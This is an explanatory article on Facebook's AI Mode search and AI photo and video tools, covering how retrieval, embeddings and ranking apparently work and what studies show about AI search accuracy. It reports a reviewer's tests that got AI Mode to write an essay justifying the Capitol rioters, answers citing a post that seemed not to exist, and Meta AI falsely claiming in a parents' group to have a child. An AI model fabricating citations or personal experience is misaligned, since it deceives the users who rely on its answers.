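# Facebook's AI Mode search and AI photo and video tools, launched in June 2026

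## What Meta announced on 15 June 2026

Facebook is a social network on which people post text, photos and videos, join discussion groups, and buy and sell second-hand goods. Its owner, the American company Meta, also runs Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2026 that more than two billion people use Facebook every day (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026).

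On Monday 15 June 2026, Meta announced several AI features for Facebook. The most prominent is AI Mode, a search tab where a user types a question and Meta's AI assistant writes an answer from other people's public posts. The others are new collage templates and video effects for the photos on a user's phone, and ready-made edits that change the clothes, hair or accessories of the person in a photo. All these tools use material that people have already written or photographed, usually for some other purpose, so each raises questions of permission.

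### The features

In Meta's *New AI Tools to Help You Make Things Happen on Facebook*, the company's announcement, AI Mode gets two short paragraphs. Meta promised answers "grounded in what people are saying publicly across our apps", with Groups and Reels as its examples, and contrasted them with a generic list of search results. The tab appears beside older search options such as People and Marketplace, and users can ask follow-up questions once they have an answer, as Jungco (2026), in *Meta’s New Facebook ‘AI Mode’ Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts*, reported, relying on The Verge for the placement. (Google's search engine has an older feature of the same name, Google's AI Mode, which is a separate product.)

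The second item was an update to camera roll suggestions, an existing feature in which Facebook proposes collages and videos made from the photos on a user's phone, including photos the user has never shared. Meta added "collage cutout" templates, one of which gathers the past month's pictures of time with friends, and transition effects that join clips into a stylised montage. The user sees the finished collage or video and decides whether to post it.

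Meta also added new presets, which are edits that the user picks by tapping instead of describing the change in words. Someone making a story can tap the AI Edit icon and select Wear It, and someone changing a profile picture can tap "Restyle profile picture with AI" and select Wardrobe. Meta's example was a sports fan who adds a team jersey to a photo without owning one. Meta probably chose this example because the men's football World Cup had started four days earlier.

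Some coverage of the announcement also lists AI features that Meta has added to Facebook separately. Jungco, drawing on TechCrunch, mentioned animated profile pictures, AI-written replies for Marketplace sellers, and tools that suggest posting times to creators and summarise their audience's comments.

### What "opt-in" applied to

In the announcement, Meta twice described camera roll suggestions as "opt-in", meaning they are off until the user agrees to them, and both times added that users can turn them off. The term also covers the new collage templates and transitions, which are part of camera roll suggestions. Meta did not use the term for the clothing, hair and accessory presets or for AI Mode.

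Meta did not promise a way to turn off the photo presets, though some summaries could give the impression that it had. Particle.news' *Meta Brings Muse Spark-Powered AI Mode to Facebook* (2026) grouped the collages, transitions and photo presets in one sentence that opens with "opt-in" and ends by saying users can turn the tools off at any time.

Meta used the reassuring term "opt-in" for only one feature, and the term should be kept for that one. Applying it to edits such as adding a jersey matters little for the person editing, who has to tap to get the edit, but anyone else in the photo has made no such choice. Similarly, people who ask AI Mode a question have chosen to open the tab, but someone whose old comment appears in the answer may not know the tab exists.

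### Who can see what on Facebook

On Facebook, posting "publicly" means setting a post's audience to Public, which is everybody, including people with no Facebook account. Users can instead choose Friends, the people they have connected with, or narrower audiences, down to Only Me.

Unlike a post, a comment takes its audience from the post it appears under. Someone who restricts every post to friends still writes in public when commenting on a newspaper's or local council's page.

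Groups are for people with something in common, such as a neighbourhood, a breed of dog or an illness. Who can read a discussion depends on the group's setting, which members can't change for individual posts. Anyone can read posts in a public group, but only members can read those in a private one. A private group may still have tens of thousands of members, so posts there are hardly secret.

Reels are short videos that also have an audience setting, and a creator who wants strangers to watch will choose Public. Stories are photos and clips that disappear from view after 24 hours. The tool for making them includes Wear It, and a Wear It edit in a story reaches only the audience the user has set for stories. Anyone can see a user's current profile picture, so a Wardrobe edit used as one is visible to everyone.

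AI Mode draws on public content, meaning posts, comments, Reels and Group discussions whose audience setting lets anyone see them. Meta gave Groups and Reels only as examples, and the phrase "across our apps" implies that AI Mode also draws on public content from Meta's other apps.

### Language models, retrieval, grounding and hallucination

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it calculates how likely each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The likelihoods come from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing. With enough text and further training on questions and answers, the model can hold a conversation, explain a tax form or write working software.

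Such a model has two drawbacks as a search tool when used alone. It contains nothing that people posted after its training ended. It also stores patterns rather than a file of checked facts, and a fluent false sentence can fit those patterns about as well as a true one.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. Suppose a parent asks which local swimming pool is warm enough for a baby. A search system first looks through stored items and finds, say, a 2023 comment praising the pool on Mill Road, a Reel filmed there, and a thread in a parents' group. It passes these to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Basing the answer on retrieved items, as well as what the model learned in training, is called grounding. Meta did not explain in its announcement how AI Mode works, but "grounded" is the industry's usual term for this method.

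A hallucination is a statement by a model that its sources do not support. The answer about the pool would contain one if it gave Sunday opening hours when none of the three items mentioned Sundays, or if it cited a comment that nobody wrote. Grounding makes hallucinations less common but does not eliminate them.

A grounded answer can still be wrong if its source is out of date. The 2023 comment may have been accurate at the time, but the boiler may have failed since. An answer that faithfully repeats the comment would then be well grounded, but a baby would still end up cold. The early worry about AI Mode was largely about this kind of error. According to Jungco, TechCrunch asked whether answers built on public posts might bring up outdated or misleading information. Jungco also stressed the visibility of sources, because a user who can see the comment's date and author has some chance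 of catching the problem.

### Meta AI and the Muse models

Meta AI, as named in the announcement, is the assistant that users talk to. It is built into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Meta also offers it as an app and a website. Muse Spark is the language model that Meta said powers the assistant. Meta can replace the model without changing the assistant's name or appearance, and has done so.

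Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented it as the first of a new series from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, after nine months of rebuilding its AI systems from scratch. Meta called the model small and fast by design. It handles images as well as text, and Meta AI can use it to run several "subagents" at once on different parts of a question. For a family trip, one can draft an itinerary while another compares destinations.

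Much of what became AI Mode was already in that April text. Meta AI could show public posts by locals when a user looked up a place, or report what people were saying about a trending topic. Meta also said that Reels, photos and posts would in time appear inside answers, "with credit back to the content creators". *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, an Ars Technica report from the same day, compared the plan with Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's xAI that draws on posts on X. On 12 May Meta added that Muse Spark was starting to reach Meta AI across its other apps, including their search bars. Five weeks later, it announced a separate search tab on Facebook.

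Meta named Muse Spark as the model behind AI Mode. Llama 3, which is sometimes wrongly given instead, is a 2024 model from Meta's previous family. Outsiders could download Llama 3 and run it on their own machines, but Muse Spark is proprietary, as the Ars Technica report noted. Zuckerberg has said that the Muse family will include open-source models later.

Particle.news mistakenly reported that the photo and video tools use Muse Spark. Meta's announcement mentioned Muse Spark only in the passage on AI Mode, as the model behind Meta AI, and did not identify the system that redraws a person's clothes or hair. Meta did not release its image generator, Muse Image, until July.

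It is harder to tell which model runs Meta AI now, because Meta has released several since June. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) says it is available in the Meta AI app and on the assistant's website, in the "Thinking" mode meant for harder questions, but does not mention Facebook. Muse Spark 1.2, a coding-focused update, followed in August (Willison, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). Version 1.3, released on 2 September, again brought gains mainly in coding and in "agentic" tasks, where a model carries out a series of steps by itself (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Meta released the larger Muse Wonder on 12 October. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), software developers could use it immediately, and it would come "soon" to a product called Muse, with paying subscribers first.

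The naming is more confusing still because "Muse", without a second word, refers to a personal agent rather than a language model or Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) described the agent as proactively helping people meet their goals. Meta began offering it in September, at first only in the United States, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). News that "Muse" has a new model is therefore not evidence of a change to AI Mode on Facebook.

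The latest version Meta has clearly tied to Meta AI is Muse Spark 1.1, and only for one mode of the app and website. Facebook's AI Mode probably still runs on some version of Muse Spark, but Meta has not confirmed which one and may have switched to a newer model without saying so. The version matters because Meta reported lower hallucination rates for 1.1, so a test of AI Mode from June may not describe the tool people are using in December.

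Zuckerberg told investors in July that the number of people interacting with Meta AI each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt the assistant around Muse Spark. He gave no starting figure. The percentage covers the assistant everywhere, and Meta said people use it most on WhatsApp, not Facebook, so the growth does not measure AI Mode's popularity.

### Where and when the features became available

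"Today we're rolling out new features", Meta wrote on 15 June, referring to the search tab, the additions to camera roll suggestions and the presets. Companies roll out features gradually, to some accounts before others, so two people in the same house can have different versions of Facebook for weeks. Jungco, writing a day after the announcement, still described AI Mode in the future tense.

Meta did not name the countries where any of the features would launch. Digital Applied (2026) wrote in a marketing guide two days later that AI Mode had "launched globally", which goes beyond Meta's announcement. A launch confined to the United States is a better guess, given how Meta handled its other AI releases that year. The new Meta AI features of April and the Muse agent both began there, and Muse Spark came to Meta's smart glasses first in the United States and Canada in May. But Meta named the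 countries in each of those cases, and it did not for the June features. A user who could not find the AI Mode tab that summer could not tell from the announcement whether Meta had excluded their country or had not yet reached their account.

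## AI Mode: how public posts become an answer

People whose accounts had AI Mode opened it by tapping the search bar in the Facebook app. Meta's phrase "from exploring your Feed to searching for something specific" suggests that they could also open it from a post they were viewing, though Meta did not describe this in its announcement.

### One query, from search bar to follow-up

Johnson's June 2026 review for The Verge, *AI search grounded in Facebook posts*, tested AI Mode with the query "Summer escapes near me", which Meta had used in its publicity. The answer recommended Whidbey Island, Mount Rainier and hikes in the Cascades, all within a few hours of Seattle. The query named no place, so the system had inferred Johnson's approximate location. It could have used the phone's location, the home town on the profile or the internet connection, but Meta has not said which.

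Johnson found the recommendations solid but obvious. Some came from influencer-style Facebook posts. The material also included a map that was clearly AI-generated, so AI content was already appearing among the "real perspectives" Meta had promised.

A more specific request, for things to do nearby, brought up a swim at a community pool. The answer cited a post on the pool's Facebook page and the opening hours listed there, but it was wrong about the weekend hours. Listed hours are details that an organisation types into a form, rather than a post, comment, Reel or Group discussion, so AI Mode apparently uses a little more than the conversation that Meta advertised.

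If someone followed "summer escapes near me" with "which of these can we reach without a car?", the system would have to carry over the region and the three destinations from the first exchange. Johnson tried a follow-up on a different subject, the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the system refused to answer.

The same query can produce different answers. When Johnson asked for children's activities in Minneapolis and repeated the query later, the second answer kept some of the suggestions, dropped one and added a barbecue restaurant with a play area. Such variation could occur because the available posts change by the hour or because a language model selects among likely words partly at random.

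### Which apps supply the posts

Meta did not explain how AI Mode chooses among the eligible posts, how many it reads for one answer, whether it gives priority to newer posts, or whether it adds pages from the wider web. The Next Web's *Facebook now has an AI search engine* points out that Meta has described no way for the system to tell a dermatologist's post from a conspiracy theorist's.

Even the list of apps AI Mode draws on is uncertain, because early reports disagreed. The Next Web listed Groups, Reels and Marketplace listings. Johnson gave Facebook Groups and Instagram Reels as examples. Bonifield's news story in The Verge, *Facebook’s new AI Mode search gets its info from public posts*, used Meta's broader wording, public content across the company's platforms.

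Meta's own pages give no evidence that AI Mode draws on Marketplace, and the announcement does not mention it as a source. Marketplace listings do appear in Meta's update of 12 May, but as part of a different feature, Meta AI's shopping mode. That mode lets people search nearby listings together with products from around the internet, see them all on a map, and narrow them by price, style or distance. The Next Web may have confused the two features, since both use Meta AI and the AI Mode tab sits next to one labelled Marketplace. It's also possible that AI Mode does show listings when someone asks for a second-hand tent and that Meta never mentioned it, but the published evidence suggests that Marketplace belongs to shopping mode.

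The case that AI Mode draws on Instagram is much stronger. Meta's phrase "across our apps" suggests sources beyond Facebook, and one of its two examples, Reels, exists on both Facebook and Instagram. In April, Meta had also promised features that would "over time" cite what people share on Instagram, Facebook and Threads, and AI Mode looks like the first large step toward keeping that promise. Johnson took Instagram Reels to be included, which is probably right, although Meta did not name Instagram in its passage on AI Mode.

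It is less clear whether AI Mode uses public posts from Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X. Meta named Threads in its April promise, and "across our apps" would cover it, but neither of the June examples suggests that it is included. "Over time" could also mean that Meta will add apps one at a time. It is safer for people with public Threads accounts to assume that AI Mode may quote their posts, though they can't confirm that it does.

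### How the system probably finds posts

Meta has not published an explanation of how AI Mode works. It has described ordinary Facebook search and, in more detail, search within Groups, but none of these descriptions mentions AI Mode, so applying them to it is inference. The inference is fairly safe for the early steps, because Meta already had a working search engine over the same posts and had little reason to build another. It is weaker for the later steps, where AI Mode does something that ordinary search does not.

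The simplest description is Meta's *Facebook Search AI system*, a public page last updated on 1 April 2026. It lists four steps: the system gathers eligible results, scores each one, applies "integrity" measures (Meta's term for enforcing its content rules), and ranks the results that remain. Meta seems not to have proofread the page, because the sentence that should summarise the system still contains the template's instruction to "describe how the system works".

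Meta's engineers describe a search design in *Modernizing the Facebook Groups Search to Unlock the Power of Community Knowledge* (2026), a blog post published eight weeks before AI Mode launched. The underlying research paper is *Modernizing Facebook Scoped Search* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). "Scoped" means that the search stays inside one group, but according to the blog post, the same design powers a panel of discussions in the main Facebook search.

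In that design, the software first cleans up the query. It splits the query into units, standardizes spelling and capitalization, and where useful rewrites it or breaks it into parts. For "summer escapes near me", the system has to replace "near me" with a place at some point, perhaps producing "weekend trips from Seattle", because posts recommending an island are unlikely to say "near me". In AI Mode, a language model could do this rewriting and could split the request into islands, hikes and lakes.

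Facebook then runs two searches at once with the cleaned-up query. The older one matches keywords using Unicorn, a system Facebook's engineers described in a 2013 paper. Unicorn relies on an inverted index, which lists the posts containing each word, much like the index at the back of a book. Keyword matching is excellent for proper names, because someone who types "Whidbey" wants posts with that word in them.

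Keyword search does badly when people use different words for the same thing. In Meta's example, a search for "small individual cakes with frosting" misses every post about cupcakes. The summer query has the same problem. It shares no words with a post headed "Three days on Whidbey with the dog", but three with "Can anyone near me service a boiler before summer?"

The second path handles this by comparing meanings. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real lists are long, and no single number in them has an obvious meaning, but a toy version with two numbers shows the arithmetic. The first number measures how much a text concerns leisure trips, and the second how much it concerns home repairs. The summer query might be (0.9, 0.1), the Whidbey post (0.8, 0.2) and the boiler post (0.1, 0.9).

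The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Each list of numbers defines an arrow, and the measure is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The calculation multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two arrows' lengths. The Whidbey post shares no words with the query, but its similarity to the query is 0.99, compared with 0.22 for the boiler post.

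Meta's embedding model for Groups search has 200 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a model like Muse Spark. It has to be small because it runs for every search while someone waits. The posts' embeddings are computed in advance, but comparing a query with every one of them would still take too long. A Meta library called Faiss therefore searches only where close matches are likely, so it will miss a few.

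Facebook's use of embeddings in search dates back to at least 2020, when Jui-Ting Huang and colleagues published *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search*. Su and colleagues present their Groups system as an extension of that architecture. They acknowledge that embedding matches are harder to explain than keyword matches, where anyone can see which word matched. A search for "Italian coffee drink" might find a post about cappuccino with a similarity of, say, 0.89, but the score doesn't show why the post matched.

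Meta has not explained how AI Mode handles comments or Reels. The paper describes an index of group posts and does not mention a separate one for comments, though the useful advice on Facebook is often there. Perhaps the system finds a post first and then reads the discussion under it. Many Reels have only a few words of caption, so to find one about a swimming lake, the system would need a transcript of the speech or some analysis of the footage.

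### Ranking, with an invented example

A ranking model then orders the combined candidates from both paths. For each post, it receives keyword scores, which give rare words more weight than common ones, and the similarity score from the embeddings. Meta says the model optimises for clicks, shares and comments at once. Meta's page on ordinary search lists some of the signals used to predict such engagement, including a post's age, language and number of likes, how often people click on it, and whether the user seems to be searching for news.

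Those goals suit a list of results better than they suit AI Mode, because a person who reads a finished answer may never click on anything. Meta could have trained a different ranking model for AI Mode that favours posts useful for writing an answer. If Meta reused the old model, posts that attract likes and clicks would have an advantage. That would fit the influencer posts in Johnson's results, but one reviewer's results aren't enough to show which model Meta used.

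A small example shows how much the order of posts depends on choices users can't see. Suppose someone in Seattle asks for summer escapes in June 2026 and the search finds four posts. The posts and their scores are invented. Each post has a relevance score from 0 to 1 and a recency score that starts at 1 and halves with every year of age. The total is a weighted average of the two scores, with weights that add up to 100%.

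| Invented post | Relevance | Recency | Total at 90% relevance, 10% recency | Total at 50% each | Total at 20% relevance, 80% recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day Whidbey Island plan with ferry times, three years old | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Cabins to rent in the Cascades, one year old | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Reel of a walk at Mount Rainier, two weeks old | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
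| "Too hot in Seattle, get me out of here", one day old | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Suppose the system passes the two highest-ranked posts to the language model. When relevance has 90% of the weight, those are the Whidbey plan and the cabins, and the answer may well repeat ferry times from 2023. With equal weights, Whidbey drops to last place and the answer is about Mount Rainier and the cabins. When recency has 80% of the weight, the second post is a complaint about the heat. It's recent and roughly on the subject but contains no suggestions, so the model has only one walk to work with and may fill the gap from its training.

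Whidbey comes first only when relevance has more than about 71% of the weight. No single weighting suits every question, because a good beach stays good for decades while ferry times go out of date in a season. A better system would adjust the weights to the question. Meta is exploring something similar, using language models to adjust the search to the complexity of the query. It also plans to have language models read the posts during ranking. In April it presented both as future work, and it has not said whether AI Mode includes them.

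The real calculation is certainly more complicated than this. According to Meta's information page, a post's age is one input to a prediction about engagement and has no fixed weight, so its effect is even harder to guess from outside Meta.

### How Meta tests its search

Su and colleagues tested whether the new Groups search was better than the old one by replaying search queries inside groups and having a language model, Llama 3, grade the results. This may be why some people think Llama 3 runs AI Mode.

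The gains were very small. Under the old system, the grader judged 84.7% of the top five results relevant. Adding embeddings raised that to 85.5%, while adding both embeddings and an improved ranking model raised it to 85.2%. A looser standard also counted "somewhat relevant" posts, such as a post about one sport for a query about another. By that standard, the figure rose from 94.1% to 94.7% with both changes.

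The grader also failed to return a usable verdict in more than 10% of cases, far more than any of the improvements. The paper gives neither the number of queries nor a margin of error, so an improvement of half a percentage point could be noise. Its abstract also mentions better user engagement in live use, but the only results are the grader's scores. Meta's blog post repeats the engagement claim, again without figures.

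Embeddings still help with the cupcake problem, and an average over many queries can hide a large improvement for the few that keywords handle badly. But the grader only checked whether a post was on the subject. It would give full marks to a post with the wrong opening hours for the right swimming pool, and AI Mode would then use that post in an answer.

### From posts to a written answer

In its final step, AI Mode differs from the search systems that Meta has described, so this account is based on how grounded assistants generally work. The language model receives the question, the best posts and a set of instructions, perhaps to rely on the posts and to mark which post supports which statement. Even with such instructions, the model can still write a sentence that no post supports.

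An AI search tool can produce citations in two main ways. The model can write a marker, such as a post's number, which software turns into a link, or a separate program can compare the finished sentences with the posts and attach the closest match. In both cases, the software can check that the cited post was among those retrieved. Johnson nevertheless found a citation to a post that did not seem to exist. An outside observer can't tell whether the model may have made up the reference and nothing checked it, or the index may still have held a post that its author had removed.

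A follow-up question probably makes the system repeat the process. "Which of these can we reach without a car?" is useless as a search query by itself, so the system would first have to expand it into something like "Whidbey Island, Mount Rainier and Cascades hikes by public transport from Seattle". It could then search for new posts. Answering from the posts it already has would take less computing but is riskier, because a post about a beach may not mention buses, and the model would then have to rely only on its training.

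The refusal Johnson received could likewise have come from more than one place. Meta's ordinary search applies content rules before it ranks results, and the language model is also trained to decline some requests. Whatever blocked Johnson's follow-up had allowed the first question about the Capitol rioters, which got a doubtful answer.

### Forum and its Ask tab

Meta had tried much the same idea on a smaller scale a month earlier. In May 2026, without an announcement, it released Forum, a free app for reading and writing in Facebook Groups that looks a lot like the discussion site Reddit. Kuo, in *Meta Platforms Quietly Releases New App for Facebook Groups*, a Dow Jones report, quoted a spokesperson saying that the company tests many new products in public to see what people find useful. The Next Web's *Forum is Meta’s new Facebook Groups app* (2026) linked the release to Zuckerberg's remark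 to staff that month that he and Chris Cox, Meta's head of product, had discussed whether the company could build 50 new apps.

Forum is mostly a new interface for Facebook's existing groups. Users sign in with their Facebook accounts and find their groups already there, according to PPC Land's *Meta Forum app quietly launches as Reddit rival*, and whatever they write in Forum also appears in the corresponding Facebook group. They can post under a nickname, but a group's administrators can still see who they are. The app has two AI features, an assistant for administrators and a tab called Ask.

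In the Ask tab of Meta's Forum app, a user types a question and Meta AI compiles an answer from discussions in Facebook Groups. The answer links to the original threads, according to India TV's *Meta Forum app launched* (2026), so readers can check it. When AI Mode launched, Bonifield and The Next Web both noted its similarity to the Ask tab. The Next Web described AI Mode as the same logic applied to the main Facebook app, with a far larger pool of content.

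For "summer escapes near me", Ask would draw on group threads, in which typically one person asks where to go and many others debate the options. AI Mode can also use Reels, influencers' posts and details from business pages, so it can cover places that no group has discussed. But promotional Reels seldom include corrections such as "that campsite closed last year", which are common in group threads.

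Forum and AI Mode also serve different people. Someone who installs Forum wants group discussions and knows roughly what an answer made from them will be like. AI Mode is in the search bar of the main Facebook app, where many people are looking for something practical, such as a plumber. Because Forum and Facebook share posts, AI Mode may also use replies that people post to public groups through Forum.

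On 12 May, in the same month as the Forum experiment, Meta said it was testing "side chats", which let a member of a group chat tap an icon and get a private answer based on the group's discussion. The technique is similar to AI Mode's, but it draws on a private conversation that the person asking can already read.

### Changes since June

Meta does not appear to have announced any change to AI Mode, under that name, between June and early December 2026.

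One sign of a change is a 1 October article in the Colombian news magazine Semana, *‘Ask’ llega a Facebook* (2026), which reported that Meta had launched a tool called Ask on Facebook. Semana said the tool was meant to make content easier to reach and to help people find information that suits their interests. It has the same name as Forum's tab and a similar purpose to AI Mode. Meta may have brought the tab into the main app, renamed AI Mode, or added a third tool, but these similarities aren't enough to tell which.

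The Next Web reported in June that AI Mode was rolling out in the United States, a detail missing from Meta's announcement. If Ask is AI Mode renamed, a Colombian magazine's guide to Ask could mean that the feature had reached Latin America by the autumn, although magazines there also cover American launches.

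## How accurate the answers are

In The Verge's test of AI Mode in June 2026, the clearest mistakes concerned a swimming pool and a coffee shop. When it launched, however, some news outlets expected it to spread falsehoods. *Meta’s AI Mode is Turning Your Posts into AI Search Results* (Ditter, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, called it "a massive misinformation risk". *Facebook上线AI搜索* (Sina, 2026), from a Chinese news site, warned in its headline that it might mistake jokes for facts.

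### The Verge's test

Johnson tried to make AI Mode claim that vaccines cause autism, give a false account of who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and agree that American elections are rigged, but it did none of these. But when asked whether the people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 were "patriots", AI Mode began with "Here is the essay you requested" and gave a dubious theoretical justification of their actions. It then refused the follow-up.

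These are famous subjects, and companies that build chatbots usually prepare for them. A false rumour about a local headteacher would be a harder test, because Meta can't anticipate it and the only posts about it may be the ones spreading it. The review doesn't describe a query like that.

The practical searches gave mixed results. The sources for "Summer escapes near me" included an AI-generated map that showed Snohomish, a city near Seattle, in two places far apart. The answer to a search for things to do nearby included a mistaken warning that a community pool would be closed over the weekend. Nothing on the pool's Facebook page supported this, and its website listed it as open on Saturday.

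Johnson was also planning a family trip to Minneapolis and asked for children's activities near a downtown hotel. AI Mode found an indoor mini golf course that Johnson's earlier research had missed. It also recommended a coffee shop with a turfed play area, but the shop was in Austin, Texas, about a thousand miles away. When Johnson repeated the query, the coffee shop was gone and a barbecue restaurant appeared. The restaurant was slightly outside the right neighbourhood but otherwise suited the family well.

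The mistake about the pool is more troubling than the one about the coffee shop, because a family that believed the pool was closed would stay home and never find out the answer was wrong. Anyone who looked up directions to the coffee shop would notice the problem at once.

Johnson's trial shows that errors can happen, but not how often. Johnson described four practical searches, counting the repeat, and two of the answers contained a false statement. Even if those four were a random sample of everything people ask, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The sample wasn't random, because the searches came from one reviewer in one American city shortly after launch, and reviewers tend to write up their most interesting results. Meta may also have changed the model since then.

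### Four kinds of error

A wrong answer can come from a false or outdated post, a joke or AI-made post that the system treated as factual, or a hallucination even when the source is accurate. A check that catches one of these problems can miss another.

False posts are the hardest to catch by following a link. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, showed how easily one can get into an AI answer, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald, about the summaries that Google places above its search results. Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota championship that he had made up. A day later, Google also put him first and mentioned the victory.

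Anyone who opened the source would have found that it fully agreed with Google's answer. The reader needs a second, independent source, such as the supposed organiser of the contest. Counting posts is not enough, because five glowing recommendations of a café may all come from its owner.

The information in an outdated post was right when someone wrote it. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation that reviews technology for children, assessed Google's AI features in *Google Search* (2026). The features sometimes referred people with signs of an eating disorder to a helpline that had stopped operating in 2023. Old web pages that still list the number are a likely cause. A reader can check the date of a post, though people also repost old videos under new dates. It is safer to check phone numbers, prices and opening hours with the organisation itself.

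AI answers sometimes present jokes as fact. In the best-known case, in May 2024, Google's AI Overviews drew on an old Reddit joke and suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Google has since replaced the underlying model, so the error is weak evidence of how accurate its search is today. But a 2025 study of other AI assistants also found some answers that presented satire as fact, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

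People recognise jokes largely from context, such as the group's name, the poster's other posts and even sillier replies. A summary removes this context, so a reader who finds a suggestion odd can check whether it was a joke by opening the original discussion.

AI-made posts need a different kind of caution. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text. The program flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages it could classify, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how sources get into AI answers. That figure doesn't measure how many pages were wrong, since AI-written pages can be correct, and such detectors also make mistakes.

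Meta promises first-hand experience from AI Mode, but a post written by a language model isn't based on any. Readers can check a post for impossible details, such as a town that appears twice on a map. They can also look at the rest of the account, since someone who reviews forty beaches in a week has probably not visited them.

Errors are easiest to catch when the AI cites a reliable source but misstates it, provided the reader opens the source. When someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, its AI Overview linked to the right website, which listed Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his joining. The claim about the pool's weekend closure seems to be the same kind of error, though one of the cited posts could not be found, which is itself a warning sign.

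Meta AI has hallucinated on Facebook before. In April 2024, it commented in a group for New York parents that it had a child in one of the city's programmes for gifted pupils. At the time, Meta AI could comment in group discussions, so its false claim appeared among real parents' comments. AI Mode answers in a search tab, where people are less likely to mistake its answers for another person's comments.

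Mistakes don't always fit one category. Google's AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three cited sources, a Facebook page belonging to Marley's daughter had photos but no opening date, a travel blog was vague, and Wikipedia gave both years, and the Overview repeated the wrong one. Similarly, AI Mode may have sent a Minneapolis visitor to Texas because it misread a clear post, or because the post never named the city.

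### How often AI search gets the answer right

Google's AI search has had much larger tests. Like AI Mode, it retrieves sources and writes an answer from them, but it draws on the whole web, where social media posts are a minority of the sources. Its accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to AI Mode's.

In a test of short factual questions, Google's AI Overviews got 85% right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building and checking AI models, ran 4,326 searches for the test at the request of The New York Times. The questions came from SimpleQA, a standard set with known answers.

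Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people really search for. The errors probably matter little. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, pointed out that the scores of Google's models on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points. The second objection is stronger, because a test like SimpleQA can't include questions with no single right answer, such as "which beach is good for toddlers?"

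Between May and July 2026, Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 prompts through AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. On questions about current facts, such as who holds an office or a sports record, Google's AI Mode was right 90% to 100% of the time and AI Overviews 85% to 90%. On news from the previous few days, both were fully accurate only about 75% of the time. Their answers typically got the general story right but included wrong details. For example, both named the right disease when asked about an outbreak but gave incorrect numbers of cases.

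The drop for recent news matters for Facebook's AI Mode because people who ask what to do this weekend need current information. Among 278 prompts about history, 43% of the repeated questions got answers that differed in accuracy, depth or perspective, much like the two Minneapolis lists.

The researchers also asked questions with a false assumption, such as what the result was of a Senate vote that never took place. Google's AI Mode corrected the assumption about 80% of the time, but AI Overviews did so only about half the time. In one case, AI Overviews gave a $400 million settlement figure for a lawsuit that was still going on. A Facebook user could easily ask such a question by accident, for example by asking what time the fireworks start in a town that has cancelled them.

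In November 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? gave Meta AI the lowest score of six AI tools, 55 out of 100, compared with 71 for the winner, Perplexity. Experts judged the tools' answers to 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. The score also covers usefulness and ethical responsibility, so it isn't the percentage of answers that were correct. The test predates Muse Spark and AI Mode, so it's weak evidence about either.

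### Whether the sources support the answer

The links in an AI answer often don't fully support it. Three studies from 2026 measured this for Google's AI Overviews. One was Oumi's. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covered popular searches, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) covered health questions. All three studies split the overviews into separate statements and used AI models to compare each one with the cited sources.

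| Study | Material | Where support could come from | Share of claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending searches, March and April | Any page cited in the overview | 89% |
| Webb | 1,609 overviews on factual questions, February | The exact passages linked in the overview | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,481 overviews from 3,611 health questions, September | The pages cited for that statement | About 57% |

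These figures don't establish a decline over the year, because the questions and the strictness of the checks differed. For instance, Oumi's method would not count a supporting sentence that was two paragraphs below the linked passage.

The checking models were also imperfect. In the health study, the model was stricter than the human coders and found support for only 47% of the cited statements. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this and estimated 57%, but the true figure could be from 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

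Most unsupported claims were missing from the cited pages rather than contradicted by them. In the study of trending searches, the cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%, while the sources conflicted on another 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, when the cited pages said it only loops around the Moon. In the health study, an overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of its cited pages.

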